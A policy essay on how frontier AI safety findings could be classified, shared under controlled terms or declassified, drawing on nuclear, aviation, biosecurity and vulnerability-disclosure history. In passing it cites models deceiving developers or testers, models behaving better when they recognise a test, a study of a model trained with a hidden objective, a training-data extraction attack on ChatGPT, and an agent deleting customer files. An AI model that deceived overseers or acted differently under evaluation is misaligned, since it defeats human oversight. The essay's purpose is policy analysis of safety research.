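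Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the project security theatre. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises her argument that a model trained without nuclear secrets has none to reveal, so the classifier would be unnecessary. Her objection would be decisive if a model could only repeat its training data, but it is weaker if a model can combine public physics into something useful. The public cannot judge how often that happens because the NNSA's detailed test results are secret.

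Anthropic said it would share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Relations with the government then broke down. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, began reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to Salem, in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Anthropic sued the government on 9 March. The dispute was over contract terms for military use, not the classifier. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* lists the classifier among past projects, so work on it may have mostly ended before the review, but the review put any further testing at risk.

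Some alignment findings could be handled the same way. If government testers discovered what makes a secret model deceive people, they could give other developers test questions for their models and check the answers without explaining the cause. The developers would learn whether their own models had the fault, though probably not how to repair it.

### What a clearance costs a researcher

An outside researcher who wants a clearance may wait more than six months, and most of the foreign nationals in American AI research cannot get one. Under a narrow exception, agencies can give a non-citizen with rare and urgently needed expertise limited access to information classified up to Secret, but officials seem unlikely to use it generously for AI. In June 2026 the government briefly banned foreigners from using even a commercial model, Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's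 Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

People who have seen compartmented intelligence, and many others who have held clearances, must submit writing on related subjects to the government before they publish it, a duty that can last for life. The Supreme Court upheld this requirement, called prepublication review, in 1980 in the case of Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without permission. The government took all his profits from the book, although it did not claim that the book contained any secrets.

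The review can also cover information that is already public. Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb as a young man, submitted a memoir to the Energy Department, which asked for about 60 cuts amounting to a tenth of the text. Ford thought the information had long been public and published the book in 2015 almost unchanged. The government took no action. But he was in his late eighties, and a mid-career researcher would risk much more by doing the same.

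A clearance could affect every paper an alignment researcher later writes about how models deceive people. If she read a classified report in March and independently reached the same result in September using a public model, she would have to persuade a reviewer that she had not drawn on the report. Papers in the field can be out of date within months, so the delay could make hers worthless even if the reviewer approved it. Some of the best researchers would reasonably refuse a clearance for this reason, and those who accepted might be the ones with the least to publish.

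If a cleared researcher tells her colleagues that a published method fails on frontier models but cannot show them the evidence, they have to trust her or ignore her. They can't repeat the test, cite it or find any mistakes she made. The 1967 JASON study had four distinguished authors, but their reputations could not replace scrutiny by other readers.

### A cleared panel for alignment research

If the government classified frontier AI work, it could set up a standing review panel with JASON's independence but without some of its weaknesses. The panel might have about 40 members. In the earlier calculation, 19 cleared specialists were about as likely as 200 ordinary readers to find an error, so half of the panel could review each major finding while the rest worked on other findings or their own research. JASON's current support order works out at about $100,000 a member, so managing the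 panel might cost roughly $4 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

The panel should elect its own members, as JASON does. The government could refuse someone a clearance if it gave written reasons, but it could not propose a substitute. No more than a quarter of the members should work for AI companies, and some should be statisticians or security researchers with no stake in the methods popular in the field. Foreign members would need the exception for rare expertise, though British members could instead use clearances from their own government.

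The panel should receive a list of every classified safety assessment, including those inside special access programs, so that it knows enough to choose its own questions. It should also be free to spend at least half its time on subjects that no agency had requested. Members would need to see the raw results and run their own tests on the model. They could do both in government rooms without taking copies of the weights, which would limit what a spy on the panel could steal. The panel would still be a security risk, because its members would see across more compartments than almost anybody else.

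The right to publish matters most. The panel would write an unclassified summary of each study, and officials would have 60 days to remove specific secrets. They could not rewrite the conclusions, and the panel could state publicly whether the deletions had affected those conclusions. Members would have to submit their other writing for review only if it drew on what they had seen, and the review could take no more than 30 days. Congress would need to put these rights and the panel's budget into law, because an agency that granted them itself could also withdraw them after an unwelcome report.

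Such a panel could have helped with the Iraq estimate. Its members would have read the Energy Department's evidence on the aluminium tubes themselves, and a public summary could have revealed that the government's centrifuge experts disagreed with the CIA. A panel could also help with dangers like the one at Oak Ridge, where somebody had to combine knowledge from two places, as long as its members visited both.

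But it would do less about mistakes that the whole field shares. Officials could also ignore it, as the Atomic Energy Commission ignored its safety advisers in 1956, though they would have to do so in public. And 40 people cannot stand in for every reader who might turn out to need a finding. For example, a small developer whose model had the same fault would have only the unclassified summary, which might leave out the details its engineers needed to find the cause.

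## How can sensitive safety findings be shared without classifying them?

A cleared panel helps only with findings the government has already classified, and most safety findings need less protection than that. The people who hold them can publish immediately, publish after a delay, or give them to chosen recipients under agreed conditions (controlled sharing). People in computer security, aviation, biology and nuclear weapons policy have faced these choices, and some of what they tried failed.

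### A test in four steps

Whoever holds a finding can sort it by asking four questions in order:

1. Whom could release harm, and how badly?
2. How soon would others find it anyway?
3. Who needs it to reduce risk?
4. Would a version without the dangerous detail serve them?

If release would do no serious harm, the holder should publish and can skip the other questions. Embarrassment and lost commercial advantage don't count as harm here, though a company may have good business reasons to keep a result to itself.

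The second question matters because secrecy only delays attackers, which is useful if somebody is repairing the fault. Suppose attackers have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a weakness for themselves. If the developer needs three months to repair it, the chance that they won't find it first is 73 percent (0.9³). If the repair takes a year, the chance falls to 28 percent, and people who were never warned will have spent that year relying on a faulty model.

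The answer to the third question limits how a developer can share a finding, because telephoning is practical for ten companies but not for everyone who has downloaded an open model. The answer to the fourth often makes the choice easier. Other developers can test for a fault once they know roughly what to look for, so the developer that found it can share the exact method of triggering it later.

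Applied in general terms to six kinds of finding, the test gives these results:

| Finding | Harm from release | Time until others find it | Who needs it | Would a version without the detail do? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method for locating concepts inside a model | Very little | Months | Any researcher | No need for one | Open publication |
| Training method that makes models more honest | Rivals may get better models | Months | All developers | Mostly, without the exact settings | Open publication of the method |
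| Evidence that a model behaves better when it recognises a test | Little, unless the test questions get out | Months | Developers, testers and customers | Yes, without the questions | Open publication of the result |
| Report of an agent deleting a customer's files | Some, until developers repair the fault | Unpredictable | Developers of similar agents | Yes, without the customer's data | Delayed publication, with an early warning to developers |
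| Working weapons instructions that testers obtained from a model | Possibly many deaths | Perhaps years | A few officials and safeguards engineers | Yes, as a list of warning signs | Classification |
| Unpatched weakness in a model's safeguards | Attackers could use it at once | Weeks or months | The developer, and others with similar safeguards | Only partly | Controlled sharing until the repair, then publication |

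The training method is the most arguable entry. Controlled sharing among American companies would keep it from China, but probably only for months.

The last row also changes if anyone can download the model. Its developer can't repair copies already on other people's computers, so waiting for a repair before publishing makes little sense. One example is Anthropic's finding that "unlearning" often hid dangerous knowledge without removing it. After it was published, developers at least knew to stop relying on the technique.

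Classification is not always available, even when the test for classification supports it. Outside nuclear matters, a company that obtained the weapons instructions in its own tests would normally have to rely on controlled sharing, because the government would not own or control the instructions.

### Disclosure with a deadline

Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products follow an established routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the company prepares a fix, and both publish on an agreed date. If the company does nothing, the finder publishes when the deadline passes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps finders and companies work together, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the company releases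 a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it.

The deadline gives an outsider some power over the company. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts had no such power when the CIA rejected their view of Iraq's aluminium tubes. Project Zero reported in 2022 that companies had fixed 93 percent of the 376 flaws it sent them under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. These figures are Google's own and mostly cover large companies with security teams, but they suggest that deadlines can work.

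In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline expires. The announcements give no technical details, but they let other companies that use the product prepare for a repair.

Researchers have already used the same routine for language models. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually output text from its training data, including people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. They pointed out that blocking one prompt is much easier than removing memorised text from a model. The same is true of many alignment faults. A developer can take just days to filter the requests that lead a model to deceive people, but removing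 the tendency may require new training, and nobody may be sure afterwards that it has gone.

AI has also made flaws much easier to find, and repairs have not kept up. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its frontier models so that they can find and fix software flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of the public figures by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in a public register, where Garrity counted them as follows:

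| Status in the register | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported and awaiting a repair | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Only about 4 percent of the 5,276 distinct, confirmed flaws had been fixed after seven months. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the register and marked just 15 as fixed. Some repairs may be missing from the register, but the backlog is plainly large. Anthropic said in October that it was short of people to check what its models found. Many of those who receive the reports are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, got 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he had confirmed six as minor.

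A disclosure deadline is much less useful in these conditions. If Anthropic published thousands of unrepaired flaws on schedule, attackers would benefit most, but waiting indefinitely would remove the pressure to repair them. Alignment researchers who use AI to search for faults in models could soon face the same problem, and they have no agreed way to prove that a suspected fault is real.

### Sharing centres and the government's clearinghouse

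Banking, electricity and other industries run information sharing and analysis centres, which the Clinton administration encouraged from 1998. When a bank detects an attack, it sends its centre a description, and staff there remove the bank's name and pass the warning to other members. The bank can warn competitors without publicly admitting that somebody has broken in.

Many centres label information with the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts information to the people who receive it directly. Amber lets them share it with people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know, and a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. Green allows sharing within the wider community, and clear allows publication. The source chooses the label, and recipients need the source's permission to share more widely. A label takes seconds to apply, and recipients don't need a security clearance.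 The protocol itself has no legal force, but people follow it because they want to keep receiving warnings.

Federal law gives these exchanges some protection. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Act set up a structure for companies to share threat information voluntarily with the government and one another. It protects companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action over what they share. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps those protections in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks and utilities want Congress to extend them through 2035. But the Act covers only cyber threats and defences against them. A trick for getting past a model's safeguards might qualify, but a discovery that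 a training method makes models dishonest probably would not.

Executive Order 14409 created an unclassified exchange alongside its classified tests. Section 2, as printed in the Federal Register, required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA within 30 days. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July. It is supposed to check the many reports that AI now generates, remove duplicates, and send the urgent ones to people who can repair the software. The reports arrive through VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs. Gold Eagle supplements ordinary vulnerability disclosure rather than replacing it, according to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

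The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no figures. Experts quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that it could handle the volume. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard has set up its own coordination project, expected most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first. Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

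Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, not alignment failures. A similar body for AI safety findings could still be useful, particularly for matching reports of the same fault in different companies' models. It would need enough specialists to check reports before forwarding them, and it would be safer storing descriptions of faults than working attacks, since a break-in would then reveal less.

### The Frontier Model Forum

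The closest thing AI companies have to a sharing centre is the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, and six companies took part in the first phase: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what the agreement covers:

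- weaknesses in models, such as ways of getting past their safeguards or corrupting their training data;
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes, including safety research, testing, safeguards and the safe development of models. A company can therefore warn a competitor about a weakness with some assurance that the competitor won't use the warning to build a more capable product. It is unclear how anyone would detect a breach. Outsiders don't know whether or how the Forum enforces the agreement because the full text is not public, as a commenter complained in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

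The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that its members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of methods for defeating safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The Forum says these exchanges have led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it has not published the number of warnings or described a fault that one member fixed because of another's report. This is encouraging evidence that rivals will share some safety information without a secret government programme, though it doesn't show how much they withhold.

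The agreement suits findings about misuse better than findings about alignment. An alignment failure may qualify, because a model that deceives its own developer could count as having a weakness that compromises its "intended functionality". A better method of reading a model's internal computations fits none of the three categories, but its inventor can usually publish it instead.

### Near misses in aviation

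On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, has collected the reports since 1976. Its staff remove identifying details, send warnings about urgent hazards, and put the reports in a database that anyone can search. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except over accidents and crimes, and it usually waives the penalty for an accidental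 violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received around two million reports. Researchers can use them to read what happened in thousands of near misses, which they can't do for AI. The reports don't show how common a problem is, because filing is voluntary. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but nobody can say how much the reports helped, because better aircraft, radar and training also contributed.

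### What California and New York collect

Two state laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm: injury or death after somebody tampers with or steals a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and injury or death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth, which is closer to alignment research, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody is hurt.

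Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

New York's RAISE Act uses much the same definitions, including the one on deception, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they need to contain only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved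 the developer's internal use of the model. An engineer at another company could not learn much from a report with only those details.

Researchers do not receive the Californian reports, which the law exempts from public records requests. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* adds that the Office of Emergency Services will write a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information for the governor and legislature. New York's office is meant to issue annual public reports, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025), written before the state amended its law. Yearly summaries can reveal trends, but they arrive too late to warn a developer whose model has a fault already reported in another.

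California protects another set of documents even more tightly. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, and only staff with a "specific need to know" may see them. This state transparency law applies a rule used for official secrets to documents that are not classified.

Both laws also leave out most of what alignment researchers would want to know. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count as an incident, and neither does a loss of control that hurts nobody and involves no deception. The United crew's near miss would not have counted as an incident under similar rules for aircraft. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit minor incidents and near misses better, and that companies will share less if telling one another about a problem also triggers a duty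 to report it. The worry is reasonable, though companies have an interest in raising it. Aviation dealt with it by protecting people who report, and legislators could do the same for AI.

### Government institutes and researchers with access

Government testing bodies can exchange findings that companies would not publish. The American and British AI institutes agreed to work together in April 2024. That year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published accounts of the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two companies' access agreements with the American institute did not provide for public transparency. Outsiders therefore depended on the companies and officials to publish.

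In November 2024 the two institutes and eight others formed an international network, which did not include China. Its first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anybody could download, which avoided arguments about who could see what. The testers found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the scores, which matters when one country relies on another's results. The cooperation was still at an early stage, since the members had not yet shared a secret finding about a closed model through the network.

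Companies can also give individual researchers access under an agreement. Usually the researchers see only a model's answers, but a company could also run their experiments on the model's internal computations and release only the results. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams are a very small sample, but the result supports giving trusted outsiders more access than ordinary customers have.

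In 2024, more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue outsiders who test models in good faith, or suspend their accounts. Access agreements can also restrict researchers if they let the company review a paper before publication. A fixed review period, like the 60 days the Corson panel proposed for government comments on university manuscripts, would prevent a company from delaying a paper indefinitely.

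### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The experiments suggested that it could evolve to do so. Health officials needed to know this, but the groups' papers also described how to make such a virus.

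That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of government advisers, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. This was the fourth step of the sorting test. The advisers recognised that some scientists and health officials needed the full papers, for example to look for dangerous mutations in wild birds, so the government tried to design a system for distributing the papers to selected people.

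The US government could not set up a system in time for sharing the flu papers with selected recipients. Nobody had decided who would choose the recipients, how they would keep the papers safe, or what would happen if somebody leaked them. Laboratories and health ministries in many countries had a claim to the papers, and some of those countries had supplied virus samples for flu research. American law made the problem harder, because the government might have had to release unclassified papers it held to anybody who requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Details deliberately withheld from publication could also lose the exemption from export controls for research intended for publication. Under NSDD-189, the Reagan administration's policy on fundamental research, the main way to control such work was to classify it, but classification would have excluded most of the foreigners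 who needed the papers.

In February 2012 a group made up mostly of flu experts met at the World Health Organization and concluded that full publication after a delay would be better than partial publication. The American advisers reconsidered in March, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers and officials had given a confidential briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*, which he did under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

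The advisers may have been right to change their minds, because the revised papers explained the risks and benefits more clearly. But they had wanted restricted distribution, and its failure removed that option. AI companies and governments could have a similar argument over a finding that thousands of people need and a few could misuse. They would be better prepared if they had already decided who would receive such findings, under what rules, and who would settle disputes.

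### Locks for nuclear weapons

American officials had more success sharing a safety idea with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because he worried that an allied soldier or a rogue officer might use a weapon without permission.

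A Soviet nuclear weapon without a lock against unauthorized use also endangered Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, gave a public speech in which he explained the purpose of the American locks, but not their design, and suggested that the Soviet Union would benefit from similar ones. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, but it had other reasons to keep control of its weapons, and it is hard to establish how much the American disclosures contributed.

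*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines this case and argues that simpler safety technologies are easier for rivals to share. A government can pass on a basic idea without revealing much about its weapons. More complex methods require engineers from both sides to work together for some time, which exposes more secrets and depends on trust between the two technical communities. In the 1990s China asked for American help with weapon locks, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about its own weapons. By then designers had built the locks more deeply into the weapons, so the locks were harder to explain without also describing the weapons.

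Some alignment findings are simple enough to share easily. An American developer could tell a Chinese one that models may behave better when they recognise a test, and the Chinese company could check its own models without learning how the American company trained theirs. A method that worked only after months of adjustment would be much harder to share with a rival, even if both governments wanted everybody to use it.

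### Who gets left out, and who checks

Controlled sharing can easily exclude outside researchers. Six companies but no universities tested the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and the Forum plans to extend it to other frontier companies first. Jan Betley's group, which discovered that training GPT-4o on insecure code could make it behave maliciously, would not have received a warning sent only to members. Nationality is a smaller obstacle than it is with security clearances, because an agreement can include anyone its members trust. Export controls might still limit what an American company could tell foreigners about unpublished work. The Forum could admit a few university groups on the same terms as companies. It could also publish each warning once members had fixed the fault.

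Members may also keep their worst problems to themselves. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that threat warnings passing through the department's main automated exchange fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. An exchange that relies on a few large contributors can collapse quickly. Legal protection for people who share findings would help, as would a neutral body like NASA to receive the reports. A law could also require developers to warn a state office and other companies with similar models about the most serious faults. Companies would object that this exposed their secrets, but the warning could leave out how the model works.

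Informal restrictions can also spread unnoticed. Unlike an official classifying a document, a company employee who labels a finding amber does not have to give a reason or an end date, and the finding may stay amber for years because nobody remembers to change it. Federal agencies' markings for sensitive unclassified information multiplied in this way before 2010. California's law partly addresses the problem. A developer that cuts information from a safety document it must publish has to describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

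Sharing agreements could also require each restriction to include the name of the person who imposed it, a reason, and an expiry date. Restrictions could last perhaps 90 days for a weakness that the developer can repair and a year for most other findings. Anyone who wanted to extend a restriction would have to explain why to someone outside the company that produced the finding. A university researcher who had heard of a restricted finding could ask that same outside person to release it, or at least a version without the dangerous detail.

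## Would declassification come soon enough to be useful?

Classification expires, but often only after 10 or 25 years. By 2036, a report on how a 2026 model deceived its testers might be of only historical interest. Researchers therefore need to know when a finding would be released, as well as whether it would be.

### Five routes out of secrecy

Information can lose its secret status in five ways under the Obama administration's order:

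| Route | Who starts it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The official who classifies the information | On a chosen date or event; after 10 years by default, 25 at most in ordinary cases |
| Automatic release | Nobody | At the end of the 25th year, for historically valuable records |
| Systematic review | The agency or the National Archives | After an agency has exempted a record from automatic release |
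| Review on request | A member of the public | The agency's first answer is due within a year |
| Discretionary release | A senior official or the president | At any time |

The expiry date could be the fastest route to declassification. An official must base it on how long the information will stay sensitive, and can choose a date only months away. The ten-year default applies only if she cannot determine an earlier date.

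Automatic release is a backstop for historians. A report from December 2026 would reach the limit on 31 December 2051. Even then, an agency could exempt it if release would impair American codebreaking, impair the use of advanced technology in a weapon, or reveal current weaknesses in important systems. Many AI findings might qualify. Exempt records can stay secret for 50 years, and some for 75. The deadlines have also slipped before. The Clinton administration introduced automatic release in 1995, but later presidents postponed the deadlines and added exemptions, according to David, in *Can We Finally See Those Records?*

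A researcher who doesn't want to wait can request a review, but she has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. As with need-to-know access, she may not know that the document exists, and the agency can refuse to confirm that it does. Intelligence agencies, including the NSA, only have to consider requests from American citizens and permanent residents.

If the agency misses its one-year deadline, she can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials. Under a 17 August notice (ISOO, 2026), the panel can send such a case back to the agency, which then gets another year, plus 30 days for the paperwork. She could wait 25 months for a first answer, plus the time before the panel votes.

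The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) reported that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. In fiscal year 2024, according to ISOO, the panel decided 14 appeals, closed 44 others for administrative reasons and received 34 new ones. If appeals kept being closed and arriving at those rates, the panel would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. Two of the appeals it decided that year had case numbers from 2014 and 2015. The new rules may help, because the panel will try to settle groups of similar appeals together. But LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), a study of who uses the appeals process, argued that agencies need two years, rather than one, for a first review. It also called for penalties for agencies that fail to hand over records in a reasonable time.

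Several agencies may have to agree before a record is released. The National Archives can't declassify other agencies' records, so it sends them back to the agencies that wrote them, which may consult others. The Knight First Amendment Institute blames these referrals for delays that last decades. According to the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* (2026), declassified records may need a further check before the public can see them, such as for information that the Freedom of Information Act exempts.

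Through discretionary release, an agency head can bypass the queue and release information that still qualifies as secret if the public interest outweighs the damage, but only in "exceptional cases", and nobody can sue to force the release. Congress can also order a review by law, as it did in 2022 for information about the September 11 attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). Even so, the 9/11 Commission's 7,000-word summary of what presidents' daily intelligence briefings had said about al Qaeda was still secret in 2026, although the Commission had wanted it released. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) made it a priority for release.

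The president can move much faster. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* that President Trump had given Bill Pulte, one of his appointees, that freedom. A former official warned that careless releases could expose cyber exploits, damage relations with other countries and get people killed. A safety finding could come out overnight this way, but so could a working attack on a model. Researchers also can't rely on a politician taking an interest in their subject.

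### The limits the Moynihan Commission proposed

In 1997 the Moynihan Commission proposed that information stay secret for only 10 years unless an agency recertified that it needed protection. After 30 years all of it would be released, unless the agency could show that this would harm a person or a government activity. The Reporters Committee's *Moynihan Commission calls for overhaul of secrecy system* (1997) adds that the Commission wanted the president to put comparable resources into classifying and declassifying.

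The 10-year limit would have been stricter than the present rule, under which an official can choose 25 years at the start and never review the decision. The 30-year limit is longer than today's 25 years, but agencies would have had to show harm to keep anything classified longer.

Both limits suit diplomatic and military history better than AI. If officials had classified a finding about language models for ten years in December 2016, it would have come out in December 2026. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so the finding would have described systems that hardly anybody still used. The Commission's more useful idea for AI is that secrecy should lapse unless somebody renews it, a rule that would work just as well with a 90-day limit.

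### How the Tolman committee sorted atomic research

The American government has at least once decided quickly which parts of a large body of secret research to release. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department published the Smyth Report, a general account of the Manhattan Project. One test for including a fact was whether 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a good college laboratory.

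Scientists and companies that had worked on the project wanted to publish more. On 2 November General Groves appointed a committee under his scientific adviser Richard Tolman. Its seven members, all scientists, included Oppenheimer. They met on 13 and 14 November and delivered their first report on the 17th.

According to Quist, the committee listed eight reasons for releasing information and three against. Six of the eight concerned advances in science or technology, including military technology. The other two applied when people outside the project already largely knew the information or could easily obtain it through theory or small experiments. The reasons against were harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, and to the government's patents. The committee gave the reasons no fixed weights and expected their importance to change with events.

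It then sorted the project's subjects into three classes, which the Los Alamos physicist John Manley described in *Physics Today* in 1950:

- **For immediate release:** general-purpose instruments, fluorine chemistry, elementary reactor theory, and most medical and health research, including findings from Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **For release when international events allowed:** the nuclear properties of certain important isotopes, the operation of the production plants, and theories of how efficiently weapons worked.
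- **To stay secret until the threat of atomic war fell:** weapon designs, stocks of material, production figures and key technical achievements.

The chemists at Oak Ridge could have used some of the first class in 1944.

Getting permission took nearly four months, after two weeks of sorting. Groves approved the recommendations on 12 March 1946, after President Truman had cleared them, and reviewers received a guide dated 30 March. By the end of the year they had released about 500 documents, which many outside scientists dismissed as insignificant, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an Energy Department history. At first the Army blocked anything the guide did not specifically list as releasable, until the project's scientists objected and the pace improved. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than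 1,000.

The committee also wanted to open a few entire fields, so that nobody would have to check each paper. The government did not officially recognise any unclassified areas of research until September 1948, a delay Manley blamed on public panic about anything connected with "the Atom". Fusion, which came later, stayed secret until 1958.

The committee's members knew what mattered because they had helped run the project, and the war was over. AI reviewers would be judging findings about systems still in use. The committee accepted that close control was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years, although it thought such control would weaken the country disastrously after twenty. Someone who expects AI to decide a conflict with China within two years could make the same argument for secrecy now. But four senior reviewers wrote in August 1946 that "the facts of nature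 cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to keep them classified for even a year or two would harm the country.

### How fast a finding ages

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. Doubling at that rate means roughly tenfold growth in a year, so a safety test that worked on models doing one-hour tasks may have to work on models doing ten-hour tasks a year later.

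But METR's figure, which comes largely from software tasks, does not show how quickly safety findings lose their value. Test results for one model may be worth little once its successor comes out, but knowledge of methods and general faults can stay useful much longer. Anthropic was still using models with the fault that Betley's group had described 21 months earlier. The table compares two invented rates, with a finding losing half its value every six months or every three years.

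| Delay | Example | Growth in task length | Value left, six-month half-life | Value left, three-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | The Corson panel's period for comments on a manuscript | 1.5 times | 80% | 96% |
| 1 year | First answer due on a request | 10 times | 25% | 79% |
| 14 months | The Tolman committee's appointment to its first 500 documents | 15 times | 20% | 76% |
| 25 months | A request that the appeals panel sends back | About 120 times | 6% | 62% |
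| 10 years | Default expiry date | Too far ahead to estimate | Almost none | 10% |

Even the durable finding loses most of its value under the ten-year default, while a 60-day delay does little harm to either.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. If a fault comes with a certain level of ability, foreign governments could look for it in a downloaded model about three months after it appeared in a closed one. That is much less than the year of secrecy that the Seitz task force told the Pentagon to count on for vital information.

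The three-month gap also limits what researchers lose, because they can download the same model and look for the same fault. They would have to repeat the work, though, and might not know where to start. Two models with similar benchmark scores also don't necessarily have the same weaknesses. A flaw in one company's safeguards might stay hidden for years, whereas a rival with a weaker model could stumble on a general alignment fault at any time. Raschka compared only publicly released models, so outsiders could take longer to match a finding about an unreleased one.

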